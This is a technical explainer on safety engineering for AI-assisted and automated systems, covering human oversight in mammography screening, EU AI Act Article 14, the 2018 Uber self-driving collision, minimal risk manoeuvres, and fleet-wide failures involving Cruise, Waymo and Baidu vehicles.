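The most direct remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score exceeded a set threshold, the case went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. The AI could therefore add suspicious cases but could not lead a radiologist to dismiss one before the discussion. The three readers together performed better than two radiologists alone.

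Interval cancers are mostly cancers that human readers passed, so studies of them suggest how much such a check could add. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) ran Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms, and it detected 25% of the interval cancers. The ScreenTrustCAD account cites a figure of about half for another product. If the group discussion accepted every correct flag, the AI would cut these misses by a factor of 1.3 to 2, similar to the gain from adding a second network on the same camera. When the British study also tried the system at 12 screening sites, the threshold needed recalibrating because the images differed from the earlier ones.

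Recording a first judgement helps only if it can still affect the final decision. In a Milan study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists who received deliberately wrong AI advice changed their decisions to follow it in about a third of cases. When trainee radiologists in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reassessed images after seeing AI output and changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than themselves. A safer rule is that one person's alarm stands until a second person, who has not seen the AI's output, has reviewed it. This takes extra work, and MASAI's savings came from reducing the number of human readings.

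Attention monitoring, such as a camera that checks whether a driver is watching the road, can detect someone who has looked away or fallen asleep, but it is much less likely to detect someone who looks and defers to the machine. In the July 2026 mammography study, eye-tracking cameras showed that readers made slightly fewer fixations on cancers the AI had missed (0.44 per second instead of 0.47) and that each was slightly shorter (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56). Overall, readers spent about a tenth less time looking at these cancers, while the share of cancers missed doubled. An alarm sensitive enough to detect such a small change would probably go off constantly.

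Designers can also insert test cases with known answers into the normal work. If a reader sees one real cancer in 250 images, adding 12 seeded ones makes cancers about 12 times as common, which should counteract some of the loss of vigilance. Seeded cases can also measure how often the reader fails to correct the AI. If the reader corrected all of 30 seeded AI errors, that would support a failure probability below 0.1. But the seeded errors have to resemble the AI's real mistakes, and testers face the same difficulty when they inject failures to measure a monitor's coverage. Seeding is also harder in a moving car, where a seeded error could cause an accident.

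### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require some of these measures. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it.

The obligation does not apply yet. An amending law of July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses that the Act lists as high-risk, as explained in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the date as 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices.

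The amendment also moved machinery to a part of the Act where only a few articles apply, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 14 is not one of them. The maker of the crate-stacking robot will instead have to follow health and safety requirements that the European Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation.

The new definition of a safety function could exclude some advisory systems. Under recital 7 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), whether an AI system fulfils a safety function depends on the provider's stated purpose, and systems intended solely to assist users do not fulfil one. A supplier could therefore sell the reactor's temperature predictor as an aid for operators, even if the operators come to depend on it. According to Cooley's summary, however, the exemption for assistance holds only if a failure would not put health or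 safety at risk.

Article 14 does not set a failure probability. Telling operators about automation bias meets some of its requirements, but these experiments with experienced radiologists show that people can fall far short of being an effective check.

### What the pattern can claim

The credit depends on the human's job and on measurements of how well people do it.

| Arrangement | Credit that engineers can defend | Main condition |
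|---|---|---|
| A person responds to an alarm | Up to a factor of ten for the whole chain | Minutes to act, regular drills, and a low enough miss rate if AI raises the alarm |
| A person decides first and AI checks afterwards | The person's own reliability, plus any measured gain from the AI | The AI cannot cancel the person's alarm |
| A person approves AI proposals | Only what tests with wrong proposals show, which was less than a factor of two in mammography | The person has separate information and time to use it |
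| A person watches an automatic system | None for hazards that develop in seconds | More only if the hazard develops slowly and something conventional raises an alarm |

None of these reaches SIL 1 through the human alone. A plant that needs to reduce risk by more than a factor of ten could make the operator part of a safety instrumented system, but an AI adviser in that system would then need the same kind of evidence as any other learned component in a safety function. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes HSE advice from 1997 that the ultimate safety of a plant should not depend on an operator's response to a control-system alarm.

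The reactor should therefore have a conventional trip that shuts it down at a set temperature, regardless of what the network proposes and the operator approves. The credit given to the operator still affects the design. Suppose the network proposes a dangerous setting once in 1,000 hours, or nearly nine times a year. If the operator stops nine in ten of these, there will be fewer than one demand a year on the trip, and it could have a low-demand rating. If the operator does only as well as the very experienced radiologists, there will be almost five.

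## How did layered fallbacks fail in the 2018 Uber collision?

A reactor with a conventional trip still has protection when the network and the operator are both wrong. Uber's self-driving test cars had a similar safeguard, Volvo's built-in emergency braking system, but Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

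The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the collision from the car's recorded data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the following timeline.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
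| 5.2 | 45 mph | Lidar detected an unknown object, which the system expected to stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The classification switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | The system classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that it would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | The system classified her as an unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it |
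| 1.2 | 43 mph | The system classified her as a bicycle fully in the car's path, recognised an emergency and suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | 40 mph | Suppression ended, an alert sounded and the system planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator took the steering wheel |
| 0 | 39 mph | Impact |

The car had slowed mainly because its route included a right turn at the next junction. The NTSB could not tell whether the emergency slowdown had begun before the operator took over. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

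### Why the system recognised the danger so late

Uber's system, which relied partly on machine learning, combined lidar, radar and cameras to detect and classify objects. It predicted an object's path using the object's past positions and a goal that depended on its type. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, normally had the goal of following that lane. Unknown objects had no goal, so the system predicted that they would stay where they were.

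Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the object's past positions and treated it as new. A single position doesn't show which way something is moving. At 3.9 seconds before impact, Herzberg entered the lane next to the car's, and 2.4 seconds later she was partly in the car's lane. The lanes were about 4.1 metres wide, so she was crossing at a brisk walking pace. Had the system kept her earlier positions, it could have extended that movement forward to predict where she was heading.

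The software also could not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's measured movement, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

The emergency logic used the same predictions as the driving function, so it could not correct them. The car detected something 4.4 seconds before it recognised an emergency, but it had no separate check for a solid object moving towards its lane.

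### An emergency response that waited one second

The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and increases in braking to 5 m/s² each second. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software treated the situation as an emergency and suppressed braking for one second. During this "action suppression", it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over in the meantime, but received no alert. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could otherwise cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres.

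If the danger remained after one second, the software braked up to its limits only if this would still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

Together, these rules ruled out hard braking in most real emergencies. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, or about 45 mph, and recognises a stationary obstacle 25 metres ahead. The deceleration it needs is

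20² / (2 × 25) = 8 m/s²

This is above the limit, so the software waits. One second later the obstacle is 5 metres away, and stopping would require a deceleration of 40 m/s², several times what a car's brakes can achieve. The system could brake hard after the delay only if the hazard had lessened on its own, for example because a car ahead had sped up.

Herzberg was about 22 metres away when the system recognised the emergency. By a rough calculation that ignores brake delay, braking immediately within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 to about 30 mph. If the software could have increased its braking four times as fast, as Uber later allowed, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph.

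NTSB accepted that a short suppression may be reasonable in a system under development, where engineers expect errors. It objected to combining that delay with a design that did not brake hard once a crash had become unavoidable. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the operator was the primary countermeasure in these situations. The operator's first alert about Herzberg came 0.2 seconds before impact.

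### The braking system that Uber switched off

Volvo's City Safety system used its own radar and camera to warn the driver and then brake for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. It was therefore the only automatic layer that did not depend on Uber's perception software.

Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible for two reasons. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each system could misinterpret the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent braking commands. Uber therefore had Volvo's system deactivate automatically whenever Uber's own system was driving.

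After the collision, Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done in 20 versions of the encounter, varying Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. Even with no response from the driver, the simulated car avoided her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

Slowing down without stopping could have been enough to avoid her, because it would have given her more time to get clear. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) cites a police calculation that she needed to walk only another 2.1 feet (64 centimetres), which would have taken less than half a second at her pace.

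The simulation shows that City Safety would probably have had enough time and braking force to prevent her death if it had detected her. It does not show how likely detection was, because Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally. The 17 successes therefore do not mean that the system was 85% reliable, even for this type of encounter. The simulation also left out the radar interference that had led Uber to disable City Safety, so it does not show what would have happened if Uber had left the system on.

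The results for the other three versions also look optimistic. According to the NTSB, City Safety could respond to pedestrians or cyclists only at speeds up to 43 mph, and could reduce the car's speed by no more than 30 mph. Slowing from about 44 mph to below 10 mph would exceed both limits.

Physical tests provide some independent evidence that Volvo's City Safety system could have helped. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the collision on a closed course, using the same model of Volvo at the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. In tests by Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, another Volvo with the same generation of technology avoided an adult dummy crossing its path at speeds up to 37 mph. The NTSB concluded only that City Safety might have prevented the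 collision or made it less severe.

### The operator as the last layer

With City Safety off and automatic hard braking largely unavailable, the car depended on its operator. Uber required operators to watch the road with their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake pedal. The operator in Tempe had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin braking in time. The operator was streaming a television programme on a phone and spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards it. About 23 minutes before the collision, on the same stretch of road, one of these glances lasted 26.5 seconds. Just before the collision, the operator looked down for about five seconds and looked up one second before impact.

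People tend to become less watchful when automation seldom fails, and Uber had weakened the measures that could have compensated for this. Until autumn 2017, each car carried a second person who recorded unusual events. Uber then simplified the recording with a tablet, gave the task to the operator, and removed the second person, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB regarded the second person as an extra lookout whose presence also reminded the operator to pay attention. After the change, the operator sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

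Uber had cameras that filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, reviews identified 18 operators who had broken the company's phone policy. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked recordings of the operator in Tempe.

### NTSB's findings and Uber's changes

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system while distracted by the phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the fact that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

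NTSB also concluded that disabling Volvo's warning and braking functions without fully replacing them had removed a layer of redundancy. It made a similar finding about removing the second operator.

The human-factors website Visual Expert calls NTSB's conclusions highly surprising because NTSB accepted that people are poor at monitoring automation. Naming the operator as the probable cause does seem to put the most emphasis on the layer most likely to fail. But NTSB's other findings show that it did not think a more attentive operator would be a sufficient remedy.

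Uber stopped testing on public roads after the collision and resumed in December 2018, at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At 7 m/s², the lower speed alone reduces the braking distance from about 28 metres to 9. Uber also changed each of the layers:

- **Prediction:** The software kept an object's past positions when its classification changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks.
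- **Emergency braking:** Uber removed action suppression and let the system brake to reduce the severity of a collision.
- **Volvo's system:** City Safety stayed on. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for conflicting brake commands.
- **Operators:** Each car again carried two people, and a camera sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

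Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the suppression, but this applied only at speeds up to 25 mph. When Uber ran its new software on sensor data from the collision, the software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked more than 4 seconds before it. This shows that Uber had fixed the known fault, but it is weak evidence about other situations because the developers already knew which case the software had to handle.

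### Architecture or safety culture?

Two readings of the collision can each explain every missing layer. One is that the architecture was defective, because its apparent layers either shared a weakness or could not act. The other is that Uber's safety culture was the underlying fault, because the company removed protections without checking what remained.

| Missing protection | Explanation from the architecture | Explanation from the safety culture |
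|---|---|---|
| Early recognition of a crossing pedestrian | The emergency logic depended on the driving function's predictions | Uber trained operators to expect jaywalkers but did not give its software the same expectation |
| Hard braking | The delay usually used up the time needed to stop | Uber left emergencies to the operator without adequately managing the risk of inattention |
| Volvo's emergency braking | The radars interfered, and the brake module could not choose between commands | Uber tested on public roads without first replacing the capability it had disabled |
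| An attentive operator | The car did not monitor attention, and its alert came too late | Supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings |
| A second operator | A single distracted person could defeat the last layer | Uber wanted to run more cars and did not make up for the lost lookout |

The best evidence for the cultural explanation is that Uber quickly solved the technical problems once it had to. It resumed testing nine months after the collision with both City Safety and its own system active, so their incompatibility had not been a fundamental obstacle. NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* records that an internal audit after the collision recommended an independent automatic braking system for use during testing. At the time of the collision, Uber's self-driving division had a technical system safety team, but no formal safety plan and no manager dedicated to the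 risks of testing on public roads.

Sumwalt (2019), then chairman of the NTSB, told the US Senate in *Highly Automated Vehicles* that the disabled Volvo system was an example of Uber's inadequate safety culture. Macrae adds that Uber could put new software on public roads before the software had passed a defined set of track tests, and that operators could not halt testing over a safety concern.

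A better safety culture would not have been enough on its own. If supervisors had reviewed every recording and kept a second person in each car, the system would still have suppressed its braking and left the emergency to people with a few seconds to respond. Engineers can also examine the architecture before an accident and check whether any layer could brake hard if both Uber's perception software and the operator failed. In March 2018 no layer could, and an assessor could have found this from the design documents without knowing how often the perception software made mistakes.

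Someone still has to be responsible for asking that question each time the design or the staffing changes. NTSB recommended that Uber complete a safety management system, a company-wide process for identifying and controlling safety risks. Another developer has since acquired Uber's self-driving division, and NTSB closed the recommendation in April 2024. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* notes that no federal requirements govern how companies manage safety risks when testing automated vehicles on public roads.

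## What should a system do when stopping is not safe?

A supervisor can make a robot arm safe by cutting its power, because the arm then stays where it is. But a car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway obstructs the traffic behind it, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop. Designers of such machines have to decide what the machine should do after a failure and make sure that the parts it needs for this will still work.

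### Fail-safe and fail-operational designs

A fail-safe design goes to a safe state when something breaks. A factory press can do this because its safe state, being stopped, needs no power, sensing or computing. A broken cable stops the press just as the stop button does, and the press can stay stopped indefinitely.

A fail-operational design keeps performing its function after a failure. If its performance drops, engineers also call it fail-degraded. For example, a car that has lost one of its two brake circuits can still brake, but less hard. An aircraft in flight has to be fail-operational, so its recovery functions are simpler controllers or parachutes rather than off switches. A car on a motorway has to keep driving only until it reaches somewhere it can stop safely.

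A fail-operational system, which must keep working after a fault, needs more hardware than one that can stop. Two computers that compare answers are enough to trigger a stop, but continuing requires a third computer to vote or a self-test that identifies the faulty one. Self-tests do not reveal a neural network's mistakes, so a car's computers and brakes can be fail-operational even if its perception is not.

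The backup rarely has to last long. If a braking system fails once in 100,000 hours and the car needs 50 seconds to reach the roadside, the chance that the backup brakes fail on the way is about 1 in 7 million. The greater danger is that the backup was already broken when the main brakes failed. The chance of this averages about 1 in 200 if the backup is tested every 1,000 hours, and 1 in 20,000 if it is tested every 10 hours.

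### The minimal risk condition

The minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that a driverless car should end up in when it cannot finish its trip, to reduce the risk of a crash. *Intelligent transport systems* (ISO 23793-1, 2024) takes its definition of the term from the ISO edition of J3016, SAE International's vocabulary for automated driving. The minimal risk manoeuvre is what the automated driving system does to reach that state.

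The manoeuvre should stop the car as safely as possible, even if a quicker stop is available, and it may break a traffic rule, for example by stopping in a lane. Once the manoeuvre has started, the system cannot return to normal driving automatically. ISO 23793-1 sets requirements for the two simplest types, a straight stop and an in-lane stop. If a failure has disabled the driving system, a separate vehicle function has to bring the car to a controlled stop. The hardest parts for a learned channel are detecting a failure and deciding when to start the manoeuvre. The standard covers neither, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the cases.

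A minimal risk condition may still leave more risk than necessary. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) records that BSI defined the term in January 2020 as a state in which the likelihood of a collision is minimised, but by June as a stopped condition that reduces the risk. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) found a deeper ambiguity in J3016, where the term could mean either the condition that a damaged system can attain or the one that people would expect of the vehicle. Suppose a car loses its rear-facing sensors beside an empty hard shoulder. It can't check for traffic before changing lanes, so it stops where it is. That is the best condition the damaged system can attain, even though the car's brakes and steering still work and it could physically have stopped on the shoulder. If regulators accepted the attainable condition, a less capable driving system would have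 an easier standard to meet.

Three sets of rules apply the idea to vehicles on the road.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers lane-keeping systems that drive at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists, with a driver available to take over. The system brings the car to a stop if the driver does not respond to a request to take over, or after a severe failure. Possible stopping areas include a hard shoulder, the slowest lane and the car's own lane. The loss of a single sensor counts as a severe failure only if something else also affects safe operation.

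For vehicles without a driver, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a stopping manoeuvre when the vehicle reaches the boundary of its operational design domain or a failure prevents it from driving. Under the original text, which the Commission has since amended, the vehicle should aim to stop in the "safest possible place" and to brake at no more than 4 m/s² unless the failure is severe. It may drive on only after self-checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone.

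The newest rules are not yet in force. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum voted for the first global regulations on fully automated driving, with the backing of all the major car markets, according to CTV News. One version, Regulation 185, falls under a 1958 agreement on vehicle approvals. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to that agreement object within six months of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). The United States, Canada and China are not parties to it and voted for an identical text under a separate agreement. Each country then has to take that text through its own national process, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

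The new rules use the more modest name "mitigated risk condition". Under proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules determine when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. The vehicle could stop in its lane or drive to the nearest parking space. A proposal in SAE's *ADS* (2026) notes that manufacturers don't have to report a stop in an unsafe place as a failure to reach the condition, because the regulation does not define an unsafe place. The rules rely more on each manufacturer's safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Manufacturers will therefore have to justify where they choose to have their vehicles stop.

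### A degradation ladder for a driverless vehicle

A vehicle has several options between normal driving and stopping in lane. The table sets out one plausible ladder.

| Step | Typical trigger | Sensing and computing that must still work | Braking, steering and power that must still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce speed | Dirt or fog shortens the detection range | Perception in all directions, and a measurement of the remaining range | All normal functions |
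| Restrict manoeuvres, for example no lane changes or turns across traffic | Loss of a sensor that covers one direction | Perception in the directions the vehicle still uses, and its position on a map | All normal functions |
| Pull over | Loss of the main computer or of a backup for the brakes, or an approaching limit of the operational design domain | Detection of other traffic and of a free space, and a computer that can plan a path | Steering and brakes, with power for a minute or more |
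| Stop in lane | Too little sensing left to change lanes | Detection of the lane and of obstacles ahead | Brakes and some steering, with power for several seconds |
| Stop without the driving system | Failure of the whole driving system | A simple controller with a stored braking command | Brakes with their own power supply |

UN Regulation 157 already contains the first step, a maximum operational speed that depends on the weather and on what the sensors can currently detect. With the brakes from the earlier examples, which slow the car at 6 m/s² after a half-second delay, a car that can detect obstacles at 80 metres may travel at up to 28 metres per second, or 101 km/h. If dirt reduces the range to 30 metres, the limit falls to 58 km/h. On a motorway full of faster lorries, that speed is a hazard, so the car should also leave at the next exit.

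Each step down requires less of the vehicle but usually more of other road users, so it helps to start early. A car travelling at 20 metres per second takes 50 seconds to reach a lay-by one kilometre ahead, and it can no longer use the lay-by if it waits until it has lost its side sensors.

The vehicle also needs power after it has stopped, for its hazard lights, doors and radio link, so a low charge should trigger a pull-over well before the battery is empty. If the vehicle's computers, sensors and air conditioning draw 3 kilowatts, a battery with 10 kilowatt-hours left will last a little over three hours.

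### Why the fallback needs perception too

Only the last step on the ladder can work blind, and it works badly. From 30 metres per second, braking at 4 m/s² takes 7.5 seconds and about 112 metres. If the road curves with a radius of 500 metres, a car that brakes in a straight line ends up

112² / (2 × 500) ≈ 12.5 metres

to the outside of the curve, more than three lanes away. It could also hit anything that happens to be in front of it. ISO 23793-1 accordingly includes requirements for detection capability even for its two simplest stops.

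A perception failure can therefore remove the fallback together with the function. Fog that forces a car to pull over also hides the hard shoulder. Suppose that pulling over fails once in 1,000 attempts when a computer has broken down, but once in 10 when poor perception is the reason for pulling over. If a fifth of all attempts are of the second kind, the overall failure probability is

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.001 ≈ 2%

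An engineer who tested only with broken computers would have estimated 0.1%.

A backup computer with its own power supply, camera and radar can take over if the main computer fails. It helps less in fog or glare, which can affect both sets of sensors. The car can also use a stored record of what its sensors last detected. The lane markings will still be in the same place three seconds later, but a car that was overtaking at 5 metres per second will have moved 15 metres, perhaps into the space that was free.

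Fallbacks don't help when perception is wrong and no monitor detects the error, because nothing starts them. Perception can also go wrong after a fallback has started, or lead the system to choose the wrong one.

### Choosing the wrong safe state

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

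The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to move the car out of traffic after that type of collision. One of the car's cameras showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software did not track her. The software allowed the car to travel up to 100 feet to find a place to stop. The car stopped sooner because a wheel was spinning on her leg at a different speed from the others, and a diagnostic classified this as a failed wheel-speed sensor.

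The car carried out the manoeuvre as Cruise had designed it, and moving out of a live lane after a minor side impact is usually safer than staying in it. The error was choosing that manoeuvre in this case. Choosing correctly required knowing what the car had hit and where the person was. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that they would stay still after such collisions.

After a collision, staying still is the better default because moving can injure someone under the car, while waiting a minute on a slow city street seldom does comparable harm. But a car on a railway crossing has to move. The 2022 EU text requires a vehicle that has been in an accident to aim to stop and to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. A designer could read that as describing the sequence Cruise used, since these provisions do not specifically require a check for people under the vehicle. But they let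 an operator request a move to a better place at no more than 6 km/h, about half the speed of Cruise's car. The operator can look under the car before requesting the move, if its cameras cover that space.

In 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo emphasised that there were no collisions or injuries at the construction site. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing repeated entries into construction zones.

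A ladder offers little protection when a car does not recognise a closure, because nothing prompts it to slow down or pull over beforehand. Once inside, the car can endanger workers if it drives on and may block their vehicles if it stops. Waymo restricted the operational design domain for every car by pausing freeway driving in all its markets, the second such halt in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It then issued a recall (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that California's restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems.

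### When many vehicles degrade at once

Stopping can be dangerous when many cars do it at once, even if it would be the right choice for one car alone. On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from the Chinese company Baidu stopped on main roads across Wuhan. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, reports that 80 to 100 cars stopped and that there were several rear-end collisions. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours and got no effective help from the car's emergency button.

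By that account, the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a minimal-risk strategy of stopping on the spot. The police's preliminary finding was a system fault, and they reported no injuries. Baidu had not published the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), although some of its cars had returned to outlying districts in August.

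An analysis of one vehicle would not reveal this hazard. If 500 cars each stop once in 1,000 hours and block the road for 20 minutes, the average number stationary at any moment is

500 × 0.001 × 1/3 ≈ 0.17

If the cars in Wuhan had failed independently, a hundred of them would practically never have stopped at once. Their connection to the cloud was a common cause. Each car reached a stable, stopped condition, so under the reading in SAE's proposal, its manufacturer would not have to report a failure to reach that condition.

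The most direct remedy is to make each car able to finish the manoeuvre alone. A draft mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, requires the on-board system to handle an unstable connection or a loss of remote assistance by itself. Operators can also release new software to a few cars at a time, or limit how many cars serve one district.

In December 2025, Waymo cars stalled in the streets of San Francisco from a common cause outside the company, a power cut that put out the traffic lights. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests arrived faster than workers could answer them.

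Remote assistance that is reliable for one car can become unavailable to most of a fleet when many cars need help at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours of driving, and each answer takes one minute. That keeps about eight workers busy, so a staff of 15 is ample. Now suppose that a power cut makes each car ask after every five minutes of driving. Fifteen workers can answer 900 requests an hour, so only 900 × 5/60 = 75 cars are driving at any moment, and about 910 are waiting, for about an hour each.

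Crowds can have a similar effect. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that the idling cars blocked traffic for hours. This could happen without a perception failure because the cars were draining their batteries in the same jam, and a car without power can't make way for an ambulance. An operator could have reduced the problem by sending fewer cars into the area, or by recalling those with a low charge before the fireworks ended.

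### Can a vehicle choose its mode from current uncertainty?

A fixed ladder must use the same response for every situation in a class. Under dynamic risk management, the vehicle instead estimates the current risk of each option and chooses the least risky one.

For example, a car on a motorway might have a partly blinded camera and be two minutes from the next exit. Stopping in lane might carry a 0.1% chance of a serious collision. If the car estimates a 0.02% chance per minute of dangerously missing something, driving to the exit carries a 0.04% risk, so it should continue. But if the true figure is 0.1% per minute, the risk is 0.2%, and the car should have stopped. Continuing is the right decision only if the true figure is less than 2.5 times the estimate, and the car has to make that estimate when its input is unlike the data on which developers measured the network's accuracy.

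Engineers could design a press to switch off whenever the system is uncertain, but on a road it is not always clear which action is safer. Stopping is safer if the camera has missed a pedestrian, but more dangerous if the road ahead is clear and a lorry is close behind. A rule that always switches to a more limited mode when uncertainty rises would also make every car in the same fog bank stop together.

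The approach is easier to assure if designers fix most of the decision in advance. In 2013, Schneider and Trapp proposed conditional safety certificates, in which engineers determine beforehand what each configuration of a system can guarantee and under which conditions. In operation, the system only checks which conditions hold. For the motorway car, a condition might be "the lidar detects the mapped crash barrier at 60 metres or more". By the rule of three, 6,000 minutes (100 hours) of representative driving in that condition without a dangerous miss would show that the chance of one is below 0.05% per minute, the level at which driving on and stopping carry equal risk. Developers could collect that much data for dozens of conditions.

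They could not do so for a condition such as "the network is uncertain", because it covers many unrelated situations and excludes cases where the network is wrong with high confidence. Fenn and colleagues' objection to adaptive value overriding applies here too, since estimating the risk usually depends on the same perception that is in doubt. A network's uncertainty can still help choose between two modes that engineers have shown to be acceptable in the present conditions, but it should not be the only evidence that a mode is safe.

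More modes also require more testing. Five modes have 20 possible transitions, and the vehicle could make any of them at a bad moment. Switching between modes needs hysteresis, as in aircraft monitors, because a vehicle that keeps slowing down and speeding up is hard for other drivers to follow.

### What integrity can a rarely used fallback claim?

Engineers can estimate the reliability of brakes, power supplies and backup computers from ordinary failure rates and frequent self-tests, as they do for any standby equipment. The reliability of the whole manoeuvre is harder to estimate because it depends on software and perception that seldom operate in the conditions that require the manoeuvre.

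A taxi that drives 15 hours a day and needs its fallback once in 1,000 hours has five or six demands a year. That is too many for the low-demand targets, so the fallback has to meet a target in failures per hour. With the 2% failure probability from the earlier example, the rate is

0.001 × 0.02 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

which misses SIL 1. Reaching SIL 1 takes a failure probability below 1%, which 300 successful fallbacks can support. A fleet of 1,000 taxis would have that many in 20 days. SIL 2 takes a probability below 0.1% and about 3,000 successes, or 200 days without a change to the software. These figures leave out the perception errors that no monitor catches.

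The total also combines common and rare kinds of demand, and most of the 3,000 fallbacks might be responses to a dirty sensor on a quiet street. Cruise estimated in its recall filing that a collision like the one in October 2023, with a risk of serious injury, might recur once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, 300 such collisions would take 3 billion miles. Evidence for a fallback of this kind therefore has to come from simulation and staged tests with dummies, which cover only the situations the developers have listed.

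Operators can gather evidence about some rarely needed fallbacks by using them on purpose. If every taxi ended its daily shift by pulling over on its backup computer, a fleet of 1,000 would collect 3,000 attempts in three days, and each attempt would show whether the backup had failed unnoticed. Engineers could then support a claim that a taxi can pull over in ordinary conditions after losing its main computer. These drills would add no evidence about pulling over in fog, because the sensors would be working normally.
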